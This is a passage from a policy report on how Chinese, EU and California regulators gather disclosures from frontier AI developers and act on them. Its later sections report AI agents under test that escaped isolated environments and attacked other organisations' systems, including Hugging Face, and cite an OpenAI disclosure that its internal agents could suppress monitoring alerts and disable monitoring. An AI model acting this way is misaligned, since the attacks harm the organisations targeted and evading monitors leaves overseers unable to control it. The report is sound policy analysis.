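The following April the CAC and four other departments announced rules for AI services that imitate human interaction, which took effect in July 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), the rules make providers responsible for safety from deployment to the end of the service and forbid them to give records of users' interactions to third parties. By the end of October the CAC had registered at least one service of this kind. The rules may well reflect complaints about apps such as Zhumengdao, but no published evidence connects the rules to what companies disclosed when they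 registered.

Regulators may have learned more about their own workload than about AI from running the system. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of applications and was considering full review only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline registration and lower its cost to companies. Sheehan and Du argued that even a thin register would help officials see which information they lacked and give them a basis for demanding more. That is plausible, since the generative AI procedure requires much more information than the first algorithm filings did. However, the CAC could also have added those requirements because chatbots alarmed it, regardless of what it had read in earlier filings.

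### Whether Beijing learns about frontier capability

Chinese officials can test every public chatbot before launch and can delay its release. Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system of this kind could become a strong tool for governing future frontier risks. The CAC could add questions about biological weapons or hacking without building a new institution.

So far, a service's duty to register depends on its audience, not on the compute used to train its model. The national standard does not require companies to report training compute, and neither do the parts of the algorithm-filing manual that Sheehan and Du could see. A company therefore has to register a small public chatbot but not a much larger model that it uses only internally. The Interim Measures exclude research, development and use that do not provide a service to the public in mainland China, so a tool open only to a company's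 own staff is generally exempt, according to Mondaq's guide. The Chinese system gives the government less information about internal use than the brief quarterly summaries that California requires.

Chinese standard-setters did consider dangerous capabilities. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to Bit Wise, it told developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, replicate or modify themselves, write malicious software, or help create biological and chemical weapons. It did not explain how to test for any of these. The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the passage, and the final list of 31 risks does not include these long-term risks.

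The final standard requires companies to check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and to audit their software for security flaws. These checks could help officials judge whether someone has tampered with a model, but not how capable it is.

The tests could not easily measure capability even if the questions were about weapons. They score whether an answer is acceptable, and a refusal counts as acceptable. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent but refuses would get the same score as a model with no ability in chemistry. To tell them apart, testers would need to examine a version without safeguards or set tasks that measure capability directly.

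Officials may learn more than the required documents contain. They can enter any prompt into a test account, and Bit Wise reports that they seem to stay in contact with companies after launch. But all the insiders interviewed for Bit Wise expected content control to be the main concern. The CAC does not publish its testing methods, which may have changed since those interviews in 2024. The known parts of the system seem to give Beijing little information about frontier capability, though it may learn more from the parts that remain secret.

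China's newer incident rules have a similar emphasis. Measures that the CAC issued in September 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a larger cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet office. According to Mondaq's review of 2025, guidance from the standards committee that month applies incident reporting to generative AI. A provider should report immediately if, for example, serious violations of socialist core values or large data leaks occur five times within 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users. A model's escape from a company's internal test might count as a cybersecurity incident, but Mondaq's examples for generative AI are about content and data.

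In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments published draft ethics rules that come closer to covering frontier development than filing and registration do. The rules would require expert review of certain AI research and development, including work on highly autonomous decision systems. The review could take place before a project had produced anything for the public.

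In October 2026 Chinese state media reported that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax said it had registered with the Ministry of Commerce and that the registration covered some recent and upcoming models, so the ministry had at least some notice of models before their release.

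A week earlier, that ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. To apply the controls, officials would have to find out whether a model contained a restricted technology, which would determine whether the company could export it freely. If the proposal becomes law, technical facts about a model could affect a government decision more directly than anything the CAC is known to ask for. But the purpose of the controls would be to keep valuable technology in China, and a model could be dangerous without containing any of it.

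## Notifications and model documents sent to the EU AI Office

The EU, unlike China, uses training compute to decide which general-purpose models face its strictest duties. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, roughly meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer of such a model must notify the AI Office, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The office can order safety measures or take a model off the market, but it does not approve models before launch, whereas Chinese officials do so for public chatbots. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the office alone can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

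The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the office gained the power to enforce them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision during that year as very cooperative. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer who represents AI companies before the regulator.

### The first notice of a model

Article 52 of the Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the compute threshold, or after the company learns that it will. The second condition matters because training can be fast. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second, the size that President Biden's order made reportable, would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. If the two weeks began only when a model crossed the threshold, the AI Office might not learn of the model until training was over. Companies reserve computing time well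 in advance, so they usually know a model's approximate compute before training starts. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission guidance page, accordingly says that companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. However, an EU notification contains much less than the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed. The company must show that its model meets the threshold, mostly by estimating its compute, and companies can dispute how to count compute. Officials learn that a large model exists and who is training it, but little about what it can do. They can then ask the developer for more information.

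The company may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. It might show that an inefficient training run produced a model far behind the frontier. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains in the strictest class. The Commission can also place a model in that class on its own initiative, so a company cannot avoid the duties by failing to notify.

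This argument bears directly on a decision, because its content determines whether the company has to meet the extra duties. But the company has an obvious interest in the outcome and can choose tests that make its model look weak. No company is publicly known to have made such an argument.

The Commission says the AI Office has received information from developers since August 2025, but the Commission does not appear to have published the number of notifications. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published this list either.

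Without access to the list, researchers and competitors cannot compare it with their own estimates of which models exceed the threshold and point out any that are missing. Trade secrecy is a good reason to omit unannounced models, but a weak reason to omit models that anyone can already use.

### What companies must document

After the notification, the office may receive several other documents. The Act requires the technical documentation and the summary of training content. The framework and the model report come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

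| Document | When the office can see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | When it asks | The model's design and size, training methods and data, compute and energy use; for systemic-risk models, also test methods and results |
| Summary of training content | When the company publishes it | The main sources of the training data |
| Safety and security framework | Within five business days of the company confirming it | Levels of risk, the safeguards for each level, and who is responsible |
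| Model report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | The model's capabilities, risk assessment, test results, safeguards and the reasons for releasing it |

Companies send technical documentation only when the office requests it. This spares officials from receiving files they have no time to read, but they won't learn of a problem recorded in a file unless they already suspect something and ask for it. The summary of training content mainly serves copyright holders, who can use it to find out whether a developer may have trained on their work.

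The model report is the document most likely to help an official make a decision. In it, the company must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which they would no longer be. If one of those conditions arises, the office can hold the company to its own reasoning. The company must also include samples of the model's test answers and any reports by outside evaluators. Officials can use the samples to check whether the company scored its tests fairly. California officials cannot do this with the summaries they receive.

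A company may submit the report on the day of launch, so officials can use it to seek changes or a withdrawal, but usually not to prevent the release. They should have the company's framework earlier, because the code requires the company to confirm it at least two weeks before launch. But a framework describes general rules and may contain little about the particular model.

Companies also have considerable freedom in writing these documents. The framework must describe who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published on October 28, found that this part of its subject most needed clarification and offered a detailed checklist. By then companies had been working under the code for over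 a year, so officials may well have received frameworks that divide responsibility in ways that are hard to compare.

The rules for outside testing were also unsettled. In June 2026 the office invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). The code already expected companies to use outside evaluators, so a model report could include an outside evaluation before the office had settled what counted as a good one.

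### Who signed the code

The Commission's list of signatories to the code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the framework and the model report, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Commission says most relevant developers have signed.

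A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act, but it may show its compliance in another way and has no duty under the code to send the office a model report at launch. The office therefore gets the fullest documents from companies that agreed to provide them, and will know less about the others unless it asks them for comparable information. Declining to sign does not necessarily mean that a company is dangerous.

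The Commission has said little in public about the quality of the documents. It says the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks, which implies officials saw room for improvement. But the Commission does not name any company or describe any practice that changed as a result, and it does not appear to have published an assessment of any framework or model report. Officials may have persuaded a company to run another test or add a safeguard without outsiders knowing.

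The public summaries of training content are easier to judge. By August 2026, many developers had published only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### The requests of August 2026

The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives August 29, which must be too late, because Euractiv and *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) both reported the requests on August 26. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology policy, posted about AI enforcement on LinkedIn the weekend of August 29, which may explain the later date. The Commission has confirmed the requests but does not appear to have published the date it sent them.

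Some requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how companies handle outside safety recommendations, how they monitor a model's use after release, and how much access they give outside evaluators. Developers of some of the most advanced models received requests, but she did not name the companies.

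In other requests, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of training content or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Mondaq reports that the companies also had to supply detailed summaries of their training data.

The two groups probably overlapped. A Commission spokesman also put the total number of recipients at more than 30, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The Commission has not disclosed how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

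The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request falsely, but not for leaving it unanswered. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which a company that ignores the first request receives another and risks a fine only if it ignores that too. But Mondaq says that a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined for ignoring any request. The Act's text, as adopted in 2024, supports Mondaq's account, since Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request and does not distinguish between types of request.

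Either way, a company risks a fine if it misleads the AI Office, so officials have better reason to trust its replies than its voluntary statements.

### What the replies led to

*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that all the companies had replied by November 9, when Virkkunen spoke to journalists in Lisbon. Some of the companies had ignored earlier informal questions about copyright, so the formal requests seem to have been more effective. It is not publicly known whether the replies were complete, or whether the companies published their missing summaries afterward.

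By that time the office was also pursuing OpenAI and Anthropic over cases in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission at first declined to name the recipients of its requests, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the two companies' names became public in October. On November 6 the office sent both companies more specific questions. Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices.

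Both companies had already sent incident reports, but Virkkunen said that these did not give the office a complete picture. The office had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A stricter duty to report would not have helped in those cases.

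In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. They said the Commission had asked about the incidents in October, so there may have been an earlier round of questions than the one Virkkunen described. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

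If the proceedings open, the incidents will probably have prompted them more than the August replies did. Both companies announced break-ins in July, before the office had the power to demand anything. The replies could still influence which failures the Commission investigates. For example, a company that had described strong controls on its test environments would have to explain why they did not work.

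### Whether the earlier filings were too thin

The office had been receiving documents for a year when it sent the August requests. It may have needed to ask because the documents contained too little. Or the system may have worked as intended, with officials using short filings to decide where to look more closely.

The topics of the safety questions suggest that the filings lacked detail. A good framework and model report should already cover protection against theft, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. If every leading developer had given the office full accounts of these, it would have had less reason to ask. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) offers more direct evidence. Citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it reports that the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding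 their voluntary disclosures insufficient. However, Bot Mutiny is a blog with no established record, and "voluntary disclosures" may refer to the companies' public statements about the break-ins rather than their model reports.

Another explanation is that the office wanted answers it could penalise if they were false. The Act allows fines when a company gives false information in reply to a formal request. It is less clear whether they apply to a misleading sentence in a document that a company wrote under a voluntary code. Officials who were satisfied with a model report might therefore still request the same facts formally, to have them on record before an investigation. The Commission has not said that this was its purpose, but it would be normal practice for a regulator with new powers to investigate.

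Virkkunen's explanation of why some developers received no request gives some support to the view that the system worked. She told Euractiv in August that the requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in the preceding months. If so, those companies avoided a formal request because of what they had already told the office. According to EUbusiness, the Commission had promised to work closely with developers during the first year, particularly those that followed the code. But in November Virkkunen said that the August requests had gone to all the main AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with her earlier account. The companies that avoided a request may also have given the office information in conversations instead of documents.

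The copyright requests are better evidence that a disclosure duty guided officials. The Commission sent these formal requests partly because companies had not published the required summary. The missing summaries therefore meet the strict definition of decision-relevant information, although the Commission decided only to ask for more information. This is a limited success for filings to a regulator, because anyone can see that a public summary is missing without reading a confidential report.

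Notifications may have helped the office decide which companies to send the extra questions on systemic risk. How much they helped depends on which companies the office would have asked anyway. Officials hardly needed a notification to know that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train very large models. They could have learned more from a notification by a less prominent company, or about a model unknown outside its developer. No such case is publicly known, and the Commission has not disclosed how it chose the companies.

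On balance, the copyright requests show that officials could choose whom to question based on a missing document. The safety requests are more consistent with gaps in what the office knew, and Virkkunen's later remarks confirm that it had gaps in its knowledge of incidents. These gaps do not show that the confidential model reports were poor, because officials might have read a thorough report on a model and still known little about a failure its authors did not foresee.

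The office now has other ways to find gaps in what companies submit. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build products on general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee could reveal that a company left an alarming test result out of its model report, and a business customer could show that the documentation it received does not match how the model behaves. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint from such a business could lead the office to open an inquiry.

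### The decisions open to the office

The AI Office has much stronger powers than the Commerce Department had under Biden's order. If a company doesn't provide enough information to judge whether the company complies with the Act, the office can evaluate the model. This should discourage vague answers, since they can lead to a more intrusive examination. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

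Evaluating a model may require more than ordinary access to a chatbot. A draft regulation would let the Commission access a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure it runs on, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The AI Office could then test a version of the model without its safeguards to measure its capabilities directly, which the known Chinese tests cannot easily do. The draft also sets criteria for the independence of outside experts and lets companies protect confidential material.

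The Commission can then require the company to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It may first open a structured dialogue with the company and, if the company offers to reduce the risk, can make that offer legally binding. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

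Companies can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The maximum fine is therefore proportionally heavier for developers with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it, compared with 3%, or €600 million, for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

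A request for information takes the office little effort, so a missing summary or a vague framework may be enough to justify one. Recalling a widely used model would disrupt many businesses and need much stronger evidence. The office can also use the response to each step to decide whether the next is worthwhile.

By early December 2026, the Commission was publicly known to have used only one of these powers, the power to request information. It had announced no evaluations, corrective orders, market restrictions or fines under the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The filings may still have influenced the private dialogues, but the Act's confidentiality rules would normally keep the details of those from the public.

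The Commission can also act on visible harm without a filing. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation concerned X's AI tool, Grok, and followed the appearance of manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material on the platform. The AI Act's documents would be most useful when harm is not yet visible, because officials could act on a warning before anyone outside the company had reason to complain.

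Politics may affect what the office does with such a warning. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen tensions with Washington. If the Commission delays or drops the proceedings, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the companies' answers reassured officials or the likely American response deterred them.

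## California's published frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries

California relies more on publication than the EU does. Since January 1, 2026, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and a report on each new model they release. The only documents companies send the state privately are incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek penalties for violations, but SB 53 does not let officials test a model or stop its release.

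### Which companies the law covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. Companies must count later fine-tuning and other training as well as the original run. For example, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train becomes a frontier model if the company uses another 3 × 10^25 to train it further. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run intended to pass the threshold, so the law can apply before the model is finished.

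Most of the routine duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had only $400 million in revenue could train a frontier model without publishing a framework. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. When it released the model, it would also have to publish a short transparency report, which would cover facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses but need not include a risk assessment.

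SB 53 doesn't create a register of covered companies or require them to disclose their training compute. Officials can look up a publicly traded company's revenue, but they cannot easily tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has crossed the compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the law covers.

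### What companies disclose

| Disclosure | Who must make it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Continuously, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Risk summaries in the transparency report | Large frontier developers | By the same release | The public |
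| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES |

A frontier AI framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including which capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and manages risks from internal use.

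The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A framework could therefore meet the law's requirements without mentioning a chatbot's effects on vulnerable users.

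The major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, so officials who had read them probably learned little about the companies' general approach from the compulsory ones. The bigger difference was that companies now had to follow their own frameworks and explain any material changes to them.

A company has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. It could loosen a rule and release a model under the new version, and officials could be comparing that model with the old rule for up to a month.

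Large developers must summarize in each transparency report their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework. Unlike a model report under the EU's code, the report does not have to include samples of the model's test answers.

Developers may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 does not require them to send it to the state. Internal use does not trigger a transparency report, and neither does sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate or develop it.

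The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of developers' public disclosures, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added companies and criteria, so the fall overstates how much any one company's openness declined. That edition came out before SB 53's duties began, so it can't show their effect. Because the index covers subjects that SB 53 leaves out, such as training data, a company could comply fully with the law and still score badly.

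### An early model report

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the company promises in its Preparedness Framework to put safeguards in place before releasing any model rated "high" in one of the framework's risk areas. In its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

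The table sets out how far an official could check the main claims without OpenAI's help.

| OpenAI's claim | What an official could check | What would need access to OpenAI's records or systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI applies its safeguards for models with High biological capability | Whether the public product refuses dangerous requests | What the model can do without those safeguards |
| It treats the model as High in cybersecurity | Whether some of the promised safeguards exist, such as restricted access to advanced capabilities | Whether internal monitoring works |
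| The model does not reach High in AI self-improvement | Whether outside tests of the product suggest otherwise | How much the model speeds up OpenAI's own research |
| The model has not shown long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods | How it performs on outside tests of long tasks | The full results of OpenAI's tests and the basis for its experts' judgment |

The cybersecurity rating was new information, but officials learned it at the same time as the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also announced it on X. The rating was useful to an enforcement agency mainly for legal purposes, because a High rating determined which of OpenAI's own promises applied to the release.

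### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken one of those promises. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

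OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in its report on the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

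The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that helped sponsor SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's admission that its framework is ambiguous weakens its defence, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it at any time. If the framework does require both conditions, OpenAI may still have complied, but an outsider would need its test results to judge whether it was right about the model's autonomy.

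SB 53 exempts false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, but this exemption does not cover a developer's failure to follow its framework. If a court accepted The Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own interpretation might not protect it.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A spokesperson told Nolan that the office would not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny them. By early December, the attorney general had taken no publicly known action under SB 53 over the allegation or over any framework, transparency report or internal-use summary. The office may have investigated privately and found no violation.

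The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in less than half an hour. Several violations could cost more, though the statute doesn't explain how to count them. If a week's delay to install a promised safeguard cost this company 1% of its weekly revenue, it would lose about $3.8 million. Breaking the promise and paying for a single violation would cost less, unless doing so also damaged the company's reputation or led to a lawsuit under another law.

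The dispute shows that publication can help enforcement. An outside group compared a company's general rules with its account of a particular model and found a possible violation within days, without any confidential information. But companies may also respond by writing vaguer rules. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to break than a promise to apply named safeguards at a stated threshold, and SB 53 sets no minimum standard for either. A company that weakened an existing promise would at least have to publish its reasons, which might discourage the most obvious retreats.

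### Confidential summaries of internal use

Outsiders can't make the same comparison for models that developers use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Lawmakers replaced publication with confidential summaries, which developers send through the online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

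A company might disclose in a summary that a model used by its own researchers had learned to get around monitoring. However, the law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to send. The framework partly remedies this because it must describe how the company assesses internal-use risks. If the company promises an assessment every quarter and then skips one, it violates the law.

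The schedule also limits how quickly officials can act. If a company finishes an assessment the day after sending its quarterly summary, Cal OES may not hear about it for three months. A company can choose a different schedule if it is reasonable and the company informs Cal OES in writing, and the law sets no maximum interval. By the time a summary arrives, the company may already have released the model or replaced it with a more capable one.

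SB 53 gives Cal OES little instruction on what to do with these summaries. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the agency must review developers' incident reports but has no similar duty to review the summaries. The law expressly allows Cal OES and the attorney general to share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

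Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This rule does not clearly prevent the agency from alerting another official to an alarming summary, and it would be strange for an emergency agency to ignore one. But an official who wanted to share it would have to find the authority outside this rule, and might therefore hesitate.

The public will also learn little about these summaries from the state's annual reports, which start on January 1, 2027 and contain only anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents and employees' reports. The law doesn't require the state to disclose even how many internal-use summaries companies have sent, and the public might never know if one changed an official's decision.

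Lawmakers had a reasonable case for keeping this information confidential. They argued in the statute that publishing it could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. For example, a detailed account of how a model evades monitoring might help someone exploit the same weakness. That argument does not apply to the number of summaries or the names of companies that failed to send one.

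### The case for "trust but verify"

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and her co-authors defend the law's general approach. Because AI changes quickly and companies hold much of the expertise needed to manage its risks, they favour letting companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. It contrasts the law with SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to build shutdown capabilities into their models and cloud providers to verify their customers.

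Ziosi and her co-authors concede that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. These gaps are substantial, and the need for a stronger evaluation system means that officials may have to trust companies for some time before they can verify much.

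Lawmakers weakened verification while negotiating the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The protections now cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report their company's violations of SB 53 to the attorney general, which could expose a false framework or summary. An engineer on another team who noticed the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

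Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, argued that SB 53 sets a very low floor. He told Nolan that a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. By contrast, some industry groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February 2026 that it was too early to judge its effectiveness. He also said that audit requirements could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

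Rapid technical change is a good argument against fixing detailed safety standards in law, but a weaker argument against audits. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework without the state deciding what the framework should contain. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, an independent auditor could have examined the tests for long-range autonomy and reported whether they supported OpenAI's conclusion.

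California has since begun building a system for such audits. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary credential for independent verification organisations. Auditors must have no interest that could impair their objectivity and must keep their reports for at least ten years. But the laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, which gives developers some incentive to seek one, especially if they expect a good result.

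Several contributors to the Carnegie report have moved to organisations with an interest in SB 53. Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, which receives the filings, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, which must submit them and supported the bill. Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins are at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and states that the contributors did the work beforehand. The moves are a reason to want evaluations from people without ties to the companies or the agency, though they do not refute the report's argument.

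### Effects on state decisions

The best evidence that published information influenced a state decision comes from outside SB 53's enforcement process. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

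The state therefore used a company's own publications against it. But SB 53 may not have required these reports. OpenAI describes its reports on the attack as part of its own effort to understand and address the problem. The attack was also publicly known by July, so the later publications probably strengthened the case more than they prompted it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance law in its caption, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public and failed to follow its internal policies. SB 53 prohibits similar conduct, and California's unfair competition law can cover violations of other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53 in this case. Suing under the other laws makes practical sense because the state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI,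 and SB 53 provides only for financial penalties against developers that break their disclosure duties.

Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing, instead of letting companies set their own rules. The announcement, in Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), linked the proposals to dozens of recent incidents and to concern about AI systems that design their successors. It cited no company disclosures from a framework or transparency report. Officials may have found those documents inadequate while preparing the proposals, but they could have reached that view from the incidents alone.

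## Incident reports and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

California and the EU also require developers to report certain harmful events soon after discovering them. The first major challenge for these rules came in 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. American state officials responded with investigations, a lawsuit and proposals for new powers. No report filed under SB 53 is publicly known to have influenced any of these responses.

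### How the break-ins came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safeguards that normally stop them switched off. It meant to keep the models in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta later said that hundreds of coordinated agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

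| Date in 2026 | Event | What officials could learn from public sources |
|---|---|---|
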